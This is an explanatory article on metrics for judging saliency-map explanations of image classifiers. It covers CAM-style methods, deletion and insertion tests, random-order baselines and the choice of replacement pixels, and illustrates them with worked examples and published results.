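# Evaluation metrics for saliency-map explanations of image classifiers: sparsity, deletion, perturbation and runtime

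## Heatmap explanations and the qualities that can be measured

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a grid of numbers over an image, each an estimate of how much that place mattered to a classifier's output. Developers use heatmaps to check whether a classifier of X-rays or animal photographs bases its decisions on sensible evidence. Class activation maps (CAMs), a widely used family, combine signals from inside a neural network into a single coarse heatmap. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on CAM-style methods and found that researchers often test the maps with different protocols. Evaluation is difficult partly because nobody has a correct heatmap to compare a new one with. Researchers therefore rely on qualities they can measure: how concise the map is, what happens to the classifier's output when they delete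 the marked pixels, how steady the map stays under harmless changes to the image, and how long it takes to compute.

### From image to class score

A convolutional neural network (CNN) receives an image as a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224. Its convolutional layers slide small filters over the grid. Each filter responds to one visual pattern, and its responses form a feature map, a new grid with high values where the pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later ones to larger structures such as parts of objects. The feature maps usually get smaller in later layers, and at the last convolutional layer they typically have only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*). This layer produces many feature maps, for example 1,024 in the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015, *Learning Deep Features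 for Discriminative Localization*) adapted for the first class activation maps (CAMs).

In the simplest design, the network then averages each feature map down to one number, multiplies that number by a learned weight for the class, and adds up the results to get the class's logit. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits of all classes into probabilities that sum to 1. "Class score" below means a class's probability unless the text specifies the logit.

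### How a class activation map is built

Averaging throws away the information about where each pattern occurred. Zhou and colleagues recovered it by changing the order of the sums. If $A^k_p$ is the value of feature map $k$ at location $p$ and $w_k^c$ is the map's weight for class $c$, then, leaving aside constants, the logit $y^c$ is

$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_p A^k_p=\sum_p\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_p\Big).$$

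The expression in brackets is the class activation map. It uses the same weights as the logit but computes the weighted sum separately at each location, so its cells add up to the logit.

Later methods use the same procedure and differ mostly in where the weights come from. They also usually set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used it to keep only evidence in favour of the class, and found that without it the maps sometimes also highlighted other things.

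For example, two feature maps with four cells each, (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 give a weighted sum of (2, 1, −0.2, −0.6). ReLU turns this into (2, 1, 0, 0), and rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 gives (1, 0.5, 0, 0).

On a real image, software must also enlarge the map to cover the picture. It does this by interpolation, which fills in intermediate values between neighbouring cells. A 7 by 7 map has 49 values to spread over 50,176 pixels, so each cell accounts for a square 32 pixels wide. As Domeniconi and colleagues point out, this enlargement introduces artefacts and hides fine detail. Rescaling the values also loses information, because the strongest place in the map receives a 1 whether the evidence behind it was strong or weak.

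The original CAM works only on networks that average their feature maps immediately before the final weights. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from standard networks and retrain them, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 percentage points of classification accuracy. Grad-CAM avoids this by using gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to one cell of a feature map is the rate at which the logit would change if that cell's value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of the map to obtain its weight:

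$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Here $A^k$ is feature map $k$, $y^c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $L^c$ is the finished map before enlargement. On the kind of network Zhou and colleagues used, the result is the original CAM.

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a feature, which can differ from the effect of having the feature. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with three feature maps whose Grad-CAM weights were 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When the classifier received only the region that each map marked, the map with the largest weight raised the class score the least.

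Score-CAM therefore obtains its weights by experiment. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and uses it as a mask $H_k$, so that places with low values go dark. The classifier then processes the masked image. With $f^c$ as the logit, $X$ as the image and $X_b$ as a reference image, for instance a black one, the weight is

$$S_k=f^c(X\circ H_k)-f^c(X_b),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},$$

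where $\circ$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The weighted sum and the ReLU are the same as in Grad-CAM. The price is one network pass for every feature map.

Four other methods come up repeatedly in the experiments on metrics:

- *Grad-CAM++*, by Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), replaces the plain average with a weighted average of the positive gradients, so that several objects of one class can all appear in the map.
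- *Ablation-CAM*, by Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), removes one feature map at a time and weights it by the resulting fall in the class score, which *Cluster-CAM* (2023) writes as a fraction of the original score.
- *Eigen-CAM*, by Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), projects the feature maps onto their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, and uses neither gradients nor the class score.
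- *RISE*, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), is not a CAM: it covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, each weighted by the class score of the image it left visible.

### Why there is no true map to compare with

Domeniconi and colleagues give an example of how judging heatmaps by eye can go wrong. If every X-ray with a tumour in a training set also has a small cross at the bottom, the classifier can learn to detect the cross and ignore the tumour. A heatmap centred on the cross is then correct, but a doctor who expects to see the tumour marked will call it a bad map.

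Hospital X-rays provide a similar example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Activation maps of 7 by 7 cells showed that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Such a token can also help a classifier predict pneumonia without recognising the disease itself, because pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from another system, Mount Sinai Hospital, but only 1.2% of those from the Clinical Center.

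When a map highlights a token or a letter, the heatmap method may have failed or the classifier may have learned a bad rule, and we can't tell which from the map alone. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested this for one feature. Their saliency maps frequently highlighted laterality markers, which distinguish left from right on an X-ray. Swapping these markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative image changed the classifier's output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. This is good evidence that the markers mattered, but it doesn't provide a complete reference map because it doesn't show how much every other part of the image contributed.

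Boxes and outlines drawn by people record where an object is, but a classifier may use something else, so these annotations don't show what it used either. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A heatmap that correctly includes the road will score lower when compared with a box around the car. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same point about its own localisation tests and treats agreement with human annotations as a proxy.

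The location of an object can still help to answer a separate question, whether the classifier uses the object at all. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammograms, the researchers tested the maps by removing the most salient pixels first and then, for comparison, the least salient. To test whether the classifier used the lesion, they filled it in from the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the score with the average fall for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The second test uses no heatmap, so it can reveal a classifier that ignores the lesion even when the heatmap correctly reflects the classifier's behaviour.

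Researchers can get closer to a true map by using artificial images. Domeniconi and colleagues placed geometric shapes on backgrounds that carried no information about the class, so a classifier with about 99% accuracy had to be using the shapes. With ordinary photographs and medical images, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier is using the object rather than the background.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

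Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the classifier used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, gives a strict version in which the map should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person expects to see. The X-ray map centred on the cross is faithful but implausible, while a map marking the tumour instead would have been plausible but unfaithful.

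The second error may do more harm because it gives the doctor no reason to doubt the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, argues that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

Researchers disagree about how firmly faithfulness can be established. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with occlusion maps, which record how the class score changes when a patch covers each part of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for the original CAM, on a scale where 1 means identical ordering. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. The figures support that ranking, but both are low, and an occlusion map is only one way of probing a network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers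 not to claim faithfulness for deep networks until the question of ground truth is resolved. That seems too strict for a narrow claim that an experiment can test directly, such as the one about laterality markers, but it is fair for the broad claim that a whole map is faithful.

Usefulness is whether the map helps someone with a task, such as finding a fault in the classifier or deciding when to distrust it. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached 82% accuracy on their test images. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and the training images turned out to show men in 78% of the pictures of doctors and women in 93% of the pictures of nurses. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps helped a developer in this case,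 but studies with people are needed to measure how often developers would find such a fault without a heatmap.

A faithful heatmap is not always useful. A blob over a whole mole is little help to a dermatologist who wants to examine the mole's irregular border, even if the classifier did use the mole. A coarse heatmap can also hide a fault. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, often in the lower lungs. Finer maps from another gradient method also highlighted monitor wiring, tubing and annotations on the same kind of image.

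### Four kinds of metric, and two meanings of "perturbation"

Sparsity metrics measure how concentrated a heatmap's saliency is. Deletion tests remove pixels in order of saliency and record how quickly the class score falls. Insertion tests restore pixels and record how quickly the score rises. Stability metrics compare an image's heatmaps before and after a change that does not alter the prediction. Runtime is the time a method takes to produce a map. A map can be sparse, stable and quick to compute but unrelated to the classifier. Deletion and insertion test faithfulness most directly, because they check the map's ordering of pixels against the classifier's response.

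The term "perturbation" is confusing because researchers use it for two of these tests. In the first, the tester removes or covers parts of the image that the heatmap has ranked and watches the class score. The map stays fixed, and a large change in the score after the most salient pixels are removed counts in the map's favour. In the second, the tester alters the image slightly, for instance by adding noise, then computes a new heatmap and compares it with the original. A small difference between the maps counts in the method's favour. When "perturbation" names a metric separate from deletion, it refers to this second test, which measures stability.

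Muhammad and Yeasin used the word to mean stability. They added noise designed to fool the classifier to images and found that Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical while Grad-CAM maps changed. In these examples, however, the noise had also changed the predicted class. A faithful explanation of the new prediction might well need to differ from the old one, but a method that ignores the class score is unlikely to reflect that change. A stability test is therefore easier to interpret when the prediction stays the same.

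### An example with four regions

The metrics are easier to compare on a case small enough to calculate by hand. Take an image with four equal regions, A, B, C and D, and a classifier whose class score for it is

$$s=0.05+0.45a+0.25b+0.15c+0.05d.$$

Each letter is the fraction of that region's brightness that remains, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). The whole image scores 0.95, and a completely hidden image scores 0.05. A dimmed region adds to the score in proportion to its remaining brightness, so if region B is at half brightness and the rest are hidden, the score is 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175.

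Two heatmaps compete to explain this score:

| Region | Contribution when fully shown | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The example is simpler than a real case because the true contributions are known and additive. In a real network, the effect of one region can depend on which others are visible. Both maps put the regions in the correct order and differ only in region B. B contributes a little over half as much as A, so the value of 0.5 in map 1 is closer to the true proportion than the 0.2 in map 2.

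## Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore pixels in the order a heatmap ranks them, starting with the highest-ranked. They need only the image, the heatmap and repeated runs of the classifier.

### The procedure

For one image, one class and one heatmap, a deletion test runs as follows:

1. Sort the pixels, or square patches of pixels, from the highest saliency to the lowest.
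2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the class score.
3. Overwrite the next group in the ranking with a replacement value, such as black or a blurred copy of the image.
4. Run the classifier again and record the score. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the scores against the fraction of the image removed and compute the area under the curve.

This area is the deletion score, and lower is better. For insertion, the tester starts with the replacement image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A larger area is better for this test.

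Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as

$$\mathrm{del}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\big(I\circ(1-M_k)+I_0\circ M_k\big),\qquad \mathrm{ins}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\big(I\circ M_k+I_0\circ(1-M_k)\big).$$

Here $I$ is the image, $I_0$ is the replacement image, $f_t$ is the class score and $N$ is the number of pixels. The mask $M_k$ equals 1 on the $k$ top-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere.

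The classifier with four regions from the previous section makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Hiding a region subtracts its contribution from the score:

| Regions removed | Score, order A, B, C, D | Score, order B, A, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Area** | **0.3375** | **0.3875** |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area under the curve for that step is 0.25 times the average of the scores at its two ends. For the correct order, the total area is 0.25 × (0.725 + 0.375 + 0.175 + 0.075) = 0.3375. Swapping A and B raises the area by 0.05, which is a worse result.

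Map 1 and map 2 both rank the regions in the order A, B, C, D, so both score 0.3375 even though they give B different values. The test uses the values only to sort the pixels, so a map with the values 1, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would get the same score.

### From pixel flipping to insertion

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced an early form of the test, called pixel flipping, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They applied it to handwritten digits, where a pixel is more or less black or white and removing it can mean flipping it to the other colour. Photographs offer no such obvious opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, replaced small regions with random values instead, and summarised the curve as the area over the perturbation curve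 (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle.$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the total number of removals and the angle brackets denote the average over images. A higher AOPC is better because it averages the drop in the score rather than the score itself. In the example, the correct order produces drops of 0, 0.45, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, which average 0.58. Removing B first lowers the average to 0.54.

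Removing the highest-ranked pixels first is called most relevant first (MoRF). A tester can also remove the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), and then, with a good map, the score stays high for as long as possible. In the example, removing D, C, B and A in that order lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.75, 0.50 and finally 0.05, and the area under the curve is 0.6625.

Removing the most relevant pixels first can favour a different method from removing the least relevant first. Schinagl and colleagues ran both tests on ConvNeXt, a recent CNN, and tracked its accuracy over 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With the most relevant pixels removed first, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.391 for Grad-CAM and 0.241 for their own method. With the least relevant removed first, it was 0.831 for Grad-CAM and 0.762 for theirs. Grad-CAM was therefore worse at identifying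 the pixels whose removal most reduces accuracy, but better at identifying those that can be removed with little effect.

Petsiuk and colleagues added the insertion test in the RISE paper and named the pair of scores that most later studies report. Restoring A, B, C and D in the example gives 0.05, 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, and the area is 0.6625, the same as for deletion with the least relevant region first. The areas match because restoring A first and removing D first produce the same images in opposite order. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that this correspondence holds for any classifier if both tests use the same replacement value. Petsiuk and colleagues used black for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, so their two scores don't correspond exactly.

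The example's deletion and insertion areas, 0.3375 and 0.6625, also add up to 1, the score of the intact image plus the score of the hidden one. The sum is the same for every order whenever the regions contribute independently, so a better deletion score always comes with a better insertion score. Real networks lack this property, and the two scores can disagree. When Wang and colleagues tested 2,000 ImageNet images, removing or restoring 1% of the pixels at a time, Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on deletion (0.082 against 0.089) but lost on insertion (0.346 against 0.357).

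Interactions between regions can cause such a split. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle from either wheel alone. Restoring one wheel raises the score, but the score falls only after both wheels are removed. Insertion therefore tests whether the top-ranked regions are sufficient for the prediction, while deletion tests whether the prediction holds without them. Using different replacement values in the two tests can also cause a split.

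### Choices that move the number

Within one cell of an enlarged class activation map (CAM), the order of pixels comes from interpolation, not from the network. Removing single pixels in that order therefore tests a finer ranking than the method produced. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen et al., 2025) avoids this by dividing the image into as many patches as the feature map has cells and removing whole patches. CAMs also contain ties, because ReLU sets many cells to exactly zero, and the sorting software's tie-breaking rule then decides their order. This matters most when the test removes the least relevant pixels first, because the arbitrary part of the order comes at the start.

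**Step size.** Coarse steps can hide mistakes in the ranking. If the tester removes two regions at a time in the example, the scores are 0.95, 0.25 and 0.05 and the area is 0.375, whether A or B comes first. The swap that raised the area by 0.05 before now has no effect.

How the area is computed also matters when there are few steps. The formula from Schinagl and colleagues leaves out the intact image and averages the remaining scores, which in the example gives 0.225 instead of 0.3375. This gap is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so with 100 steps and the same total drop of 0.9, it would be 0.0045. The shift is the same for every map of an image, so it doesn't change the ranking of those maps. But even at 100 steps it is nearly as large as the 0.005 difference between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on deletion in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Close figures from different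 papers are therefore comparable only if the papers computed the area in the same way.

Some studies delete only part of the image. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report the average drop after deleting 10 or 30 patches, so a higher deletion score is better in their tables. For Grad-CAM on ResNet50, a standard CNN, the score was 0.3559 with 10 patches and 0.6075 with 30. On VGG16, an older CNN, it was only 0.1722 with 10 patches. This lower score doesn't mean the VGG16 maps are worse, because the last feature maps have 49 cells in ResNet50 and 196 in VGG16, so ten patches cover about 20% of the image for ResNet50 and 5% for VGG16.

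A deletion curve can plot either the probability of a class or its logit. The probability depends on the logits of all the classes. If a two-class classifier gives logits of 6 and 2, the first class has a probability of 0.982. If removing a patch lowers the logits to 4 and 0, the probability is still 0.982, although the first logit has fallen by a third. The probability also changes little when the prediction is very confident. With logits of 10 and 0, halving the first logit lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. A probability curve can therefore stay flat while much of the evidence is removed, then drop sharply within a few steps. A logit curve shows the early losses, but it also shows changes that don't affect the decision.

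**Normalisation.** An image that starts with a low class score gets a low deletion area whatever the map, so the average area depends on the choice of images. If the example classifier's scores for every image in the sequence A, B, C, D were multiplied by 0.40/0.95, the curve would start at 0.40 and the area would fall from 0.3375 to 0.142 with no improvement in the map. Dividing each curve by its starting score removes this effect. Measures of the drop in score have the opposite bias, because a higher starting score can fall by more.

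The kind of object in an image can affect the average drop far more than the choice of method. In the experiment by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, the average drop for Grad-CAM on ResNet50 was 0.436 for chain saws and 0.263 for churches, while the averages of the four established CAM methods over all ten classes ranged only from 0.348 to 0.360. The researchers suggest that a small drop may mean that the object fills most of the picture or that the network recognises it by the background. A fair comparison therefore needs the same images for every method.

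The replacement value also moves the number, and is a large enough subject to have the next section to itself.

### Why a random order is needed

Because so many factors affect the area, a score such as 0.34 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is to remove or restore pixels in random order. In the four-region example, the average over all possible orders is 0.50 for both deletion and insertion, so a deletion score of 0.3375 is better than chance.

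Two studies from 2026 show how much the control can change the reading of a result. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small CNN to recognise hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a similar one to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, mostly from leaves. Both teams tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images:

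| Images | Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Hand signs | Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Plant images | The two CAMs | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.932 and 0.925 |
| Plant images | Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

An insertion score of 0.774 is well above chance for the hand signs but would be far below chance for the plants. On the deletion test, both CAMs scored clearly better than the random order for the hand signs and worse than it for the plants.

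Mandal and colleagues attribute the loss to the layout of their images. The leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so deleting a compact region can leave most of the diseased texture in place. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for such images.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the evidence were spread evenly and every pixel contributed independently, all orders, including the random one, would give the same area. For the CAMs to do worse than the random order, it must matter whether the missing pixels form connected blobs, as they do with CAMs, or scattered dots, as they do with a random order.

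A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a leaf has four equally important patches of two pixels each, and the network gives a score of 1 if at least one patch is complete and 0 otherwise. Removing the leaf patch by patch keeps the score at 1 until the seventh pixel is removed, for a deletion area of 0.8125. Removing one pixel from each patch first brings the score to 0 at the fourth pixel, for an area of 0.4375. The insertion areas are also 0.8125 for the patch-by-patch order and 0.4375 for the scattered one, because restoring whole patches completes one sooner. The patch-by-patch order therefore looks worse on deletion and better on insertion, which is the pattern Mandal and colleagues found, even though neither order in this example uses any information about which pixels matter.

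Another experiment in the same paper fits this account. When Mandal and colleagues degraded their test images, the network's accuracy stayed above 90% through the fourth of five levels of blur. With added noise, it fell from 99.57% to 67.33% at the third level and 20.16% at the fifth. Scattered black pixels resemble noise, so deleting pixels in random order could quickly harm this network's predictions by breaking up the texture across the image.

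It is unclear whether the removed pixels were black. The paper describes a blurred replacement for both tests, but the random scores are inconsistent with that. Removing a random 30% of the pixels leaves a random 70% visible, and so does restoring a random 70%. If both tests used the same replacement, random deletion and random insertion should therefore have the same area on average, as they do in the four-region example. The reported areas are 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion. Most likely, the two tests used different replacements, perhaps black for deletion and blur for insertion, as in the RISE paper. Ahmed and Syfullah describe the same procedure, and their random scores have a similar mismatch, 0.211 for deletion and 0.605 for insertion.

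The plant result is therefore weak evidence either way. The CAMs may have marked the right tissue and scored worse than random on deletion only because of the shape of the holes. Their small gain on insertion, at most 0.030 over random, may also come from shape. The deletion result for the hand signs is more convincing than it first looks, because Grad-CAM's area under the deletion curve was less than half that of the random order, even though the connected shape of the removed region should have been a handicap. The hand takes up a small part of those pictures, so there is a specific region for a map to mark.

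A better control would have the same texture as a CAM. The tester could draw random values on a grid as coarse as the feature map, enlarge the grid by the same interpolation and then remove pixels in order of their values. The heatmap and its control would then differ mainly in where their high values fall.

### Methods that optimise the curves

A developer who wants low deletion and high insertion areas can search for maps that achieve them. SyCAM, a program by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, searches for formulas for the weights of a CAM. It builds each formula by combining the weights used by Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM through addition, multiplication and ReLU. It then scores the formulas on a set of images and keeps the best one found within a time limit, which was 24 hours in the main experiments.

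SyCAM's gains were small. On ResNet50 with 10 patches, its best expression had an average drop of 0.3619, compared with 0.3601 for Ablation-CAM and 0.3559 for Grad-CAM. On VGG16 the improvement over Ablation-CAM was larger, from 0.1836 to 0.1883. For insertion on VGG16, the search returned the weights of Score-CAM. SyCAM chose its expressions using the same 3,925 images that the paper uses to compare them with the older methods. A search through about a thousand candidates will usually find one that does slightly better on a given set by luck, so the gain of 0.0018 over Ablation-CAM on ResNet50 needs a test on new images before it counts as an improvement.

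Two methods from 2026 go further by training a second network, an explainer, to produce the ranking. Ordinary training needs gradients, and sorting doesn't provide useful ones. A tiny change in a pixel's saliency usually leaves the order and the area under the curve unchanged, but occasionally it swaps two pixels and makes the area jump. Schinagl and colleagues therefore replace the strict ranking during training with a soft one, in which a region can be partly removed. Møller and colleagues keep pixels fully present or fully absent when they run the classifier, but use a smooth approximation to compute the gradients. They also evaluate only six random points on the curve for each training image.

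Even a perfect search may not find a ranking that contains the best set of pixels of every size, because one may not exist. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best area does contain them all if each best set includes the next smaller one. This condition fails if, for example, region C is the best single region but A and B together are much better than any pair that includes C. A ranking that starts with C can't have A and B as its first two regions. The ranking with the best area is then a compromise between sizes, and a single heatmap can't show this compromise.

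Ra-NEM, the method of Møller and colleagues, had the highest average difference between insertion and deletion scores across four networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, at 0.494 against 0.422 for RISE. It led on three of the networks, but on VGG16 it reached 0.395 while RISE reached 0.532. Training an explainer directly for a metric doesn't guarantee the best score on it, because the explainer has to predict a ranking for a new image, whereas RISE tests the classifier on that image.

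Schinagl and colleagues' explainer, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), predicts a map in one pass and can then adapt to the image in a few refinement steps that optimize the deletion and insertion scores. The results below are for the predicted class, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another.

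| Network | Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA, three refinement steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 |
| ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM | 0.2748 | 0.6267 |
| ConvNeXt | AHA | 0.1741 | 0.5911 |
| ConvNeXt | AHA, three refinement steps | 0.1576 | 0.6079 |

AHA halved the area under the deletion curve on the transformer and reduced it by more than a third on ConvNeXt, but Grad-CAM had the better insertion score on ConvNeXt.

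Both teams trained their explainers on different images from those they used for evaluation, so these are real gains on the metric. It is harder to say whether faithfulness improved as much, because a low deletion area can come from removing the evidence or from making holes that confuse the classifier for some other reason. Schinagl and colleagues expected an explainer trained on single pixels to exploit fine patterns to which the classifier is vulnerable, so they trained on regions instead, using grids of varying size and position. The refinement steps increase this risk because they optimise the score on the same image that is then used to evaluate the method.

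A different test can show how much of AHA's lead depends on its training target. On a set of 5,000 images, the difference between insertion and deletion scores was about 0.716 for AHA without refinement and 0.565 for TIS, which removes groups of patches and is not trained on the curves. Schinagl and colleagues then repeated the comparison with ROAD, a test that fills the removed areas with values estimated from their surroundings. AHA still came first, by 0.555 to 0.543, but its lead shrank from 0.151 to 0.012. The scales of the two tests are not identical, but a change this large suggests that a good part of the original advantage came from how the classifier reacts to black and blurred areas.

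Møller and colleagues also measured the share of the image that must be blacked out before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, this was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE. The result is consistent with a better ranking, but it adds little independent support because the measure is itself a deletion test with black pixels, and Ra-NEM's training also included black pixels.

Trained explainers also risk learning where objects usually are rather than what a particular classifier uses. Schinagl and colleagues applied an AHA explainer trained for one transformer, ViT-B/32, to another, ViT-B/16. The difference between its insertion and deletion scores was 0.650, not far below the 0.715 of the explainer trained for ViT-B/16. It was also higher than the 0.624 of Metric-Driven Attributions, an older method that had optimised its rankings for ViT-B/16 one image at a time. An explainer can therefore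 score highly on a classifier it wasn't trained for, though the transferred maps may well be accurate, since the two transformers probably rely on much the same parts of most photographs.

Such an explainer can miss the kind of fault that people use heatmaps to find. In another experiment, Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and continued training ViT-B/16 on them. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The AHA explainer, trained on the original network, still highlighted ordinary features of the sunglasses. The saliency moved to the circle only after they refined the explainer on the altered network for up to five steps. The evidence is a set of example images rather than a count of successes, but it shows the value of testing an optimised explainer on a classifier with a planted fault, where the tester knows what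 the map should highlight.

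## What replaces the deleted pixels

A classifier needs a value at every position of its input grid, so testers delete a pixel by overwriting it. The replacement value, which many papers call the baseline, can be black, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the image, noise or new content from an image generator. It has to erase the information in the pixel and leave an image that the classifier can handle. If the altered image is too unlike the training images (out-of-distribution), the class score may fall for reasons unrelated to the deleted evidence.

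### Why the two demands conflict

A mild replacement leaves some evidence for the class in the image. Suppose a blur only halves each region's contribution in the four-region example. Blurring the regions in the correct order, A, B, C, D, gives scores of 0.95, 0.725, 0.60, 0.525 and 0.50. The deletion area rises from 0.3375 to 0.644, although the map is the same.

A harsh replacement removes the evidence in the deleted pixels but also makes the image unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify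 most of the images, and most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on altered images.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, examined the same problem in the internal representations of a ResNet50 that classifies birds. They ran deletion and insertion tests on 100 images with Grad-CAM++ maps and projected the resulting representations onto a plane alongside those of 500 unmodified images. With 40% of an image blacked out, its representation was already far from those of the unmodified images. Blurring moved the representations less, probably because it keeps the image's coarse structure.

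In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured erasure by how far the logits fell, and familiarity by the distance between the altered image and the nearest training image in the network's feature space. Among the standard replacements, those that erased more information also moved images further from the training data.

### From black to inpainting

The simplest choice is to replace deleted pixels with black, but this leaves pixels that were already black unchanged and creates hard edges that a network may treat as shapes. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes a "missingness bias", in which the deleted regions themselves make a network more likely to predict certain classes, such as a checkerboard.

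The mean colour of the dataset is less extreme, though it still leaves flat patches. It is also easy to confuse with black. Many networks subtract the mean colour from their input, so setting a pixel to zero makes it black before this step and the mean colour after it. How a network reacts to flat patches depends on its training. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks. The one trained with elaborate augmentation still recognised images with much of their area replaced by the mean colour, while the standard one lost confidence much sooner.

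Blur avoids hard edges but keeps colours and large shapes, so it often fails to erase the evidence. Noise erases more, but it adds a fine texture that photographs rarely contain. Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50 eight images made entirely of replacement content, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them.

Inpainting replaces the deleted pixels with realistic content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) motivates this approach with examples in which deleting, blurring or averaging random pixels changed the prediction even though most of the content was still visible. The paper's test masks the most salient 10% to 50% of the image, then prompts Stable Diffusion, a text-guided image generator, to fill the gap with the classifier's second most likely class. A heatmap is counted as successful only if the prediction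 changes to that class.

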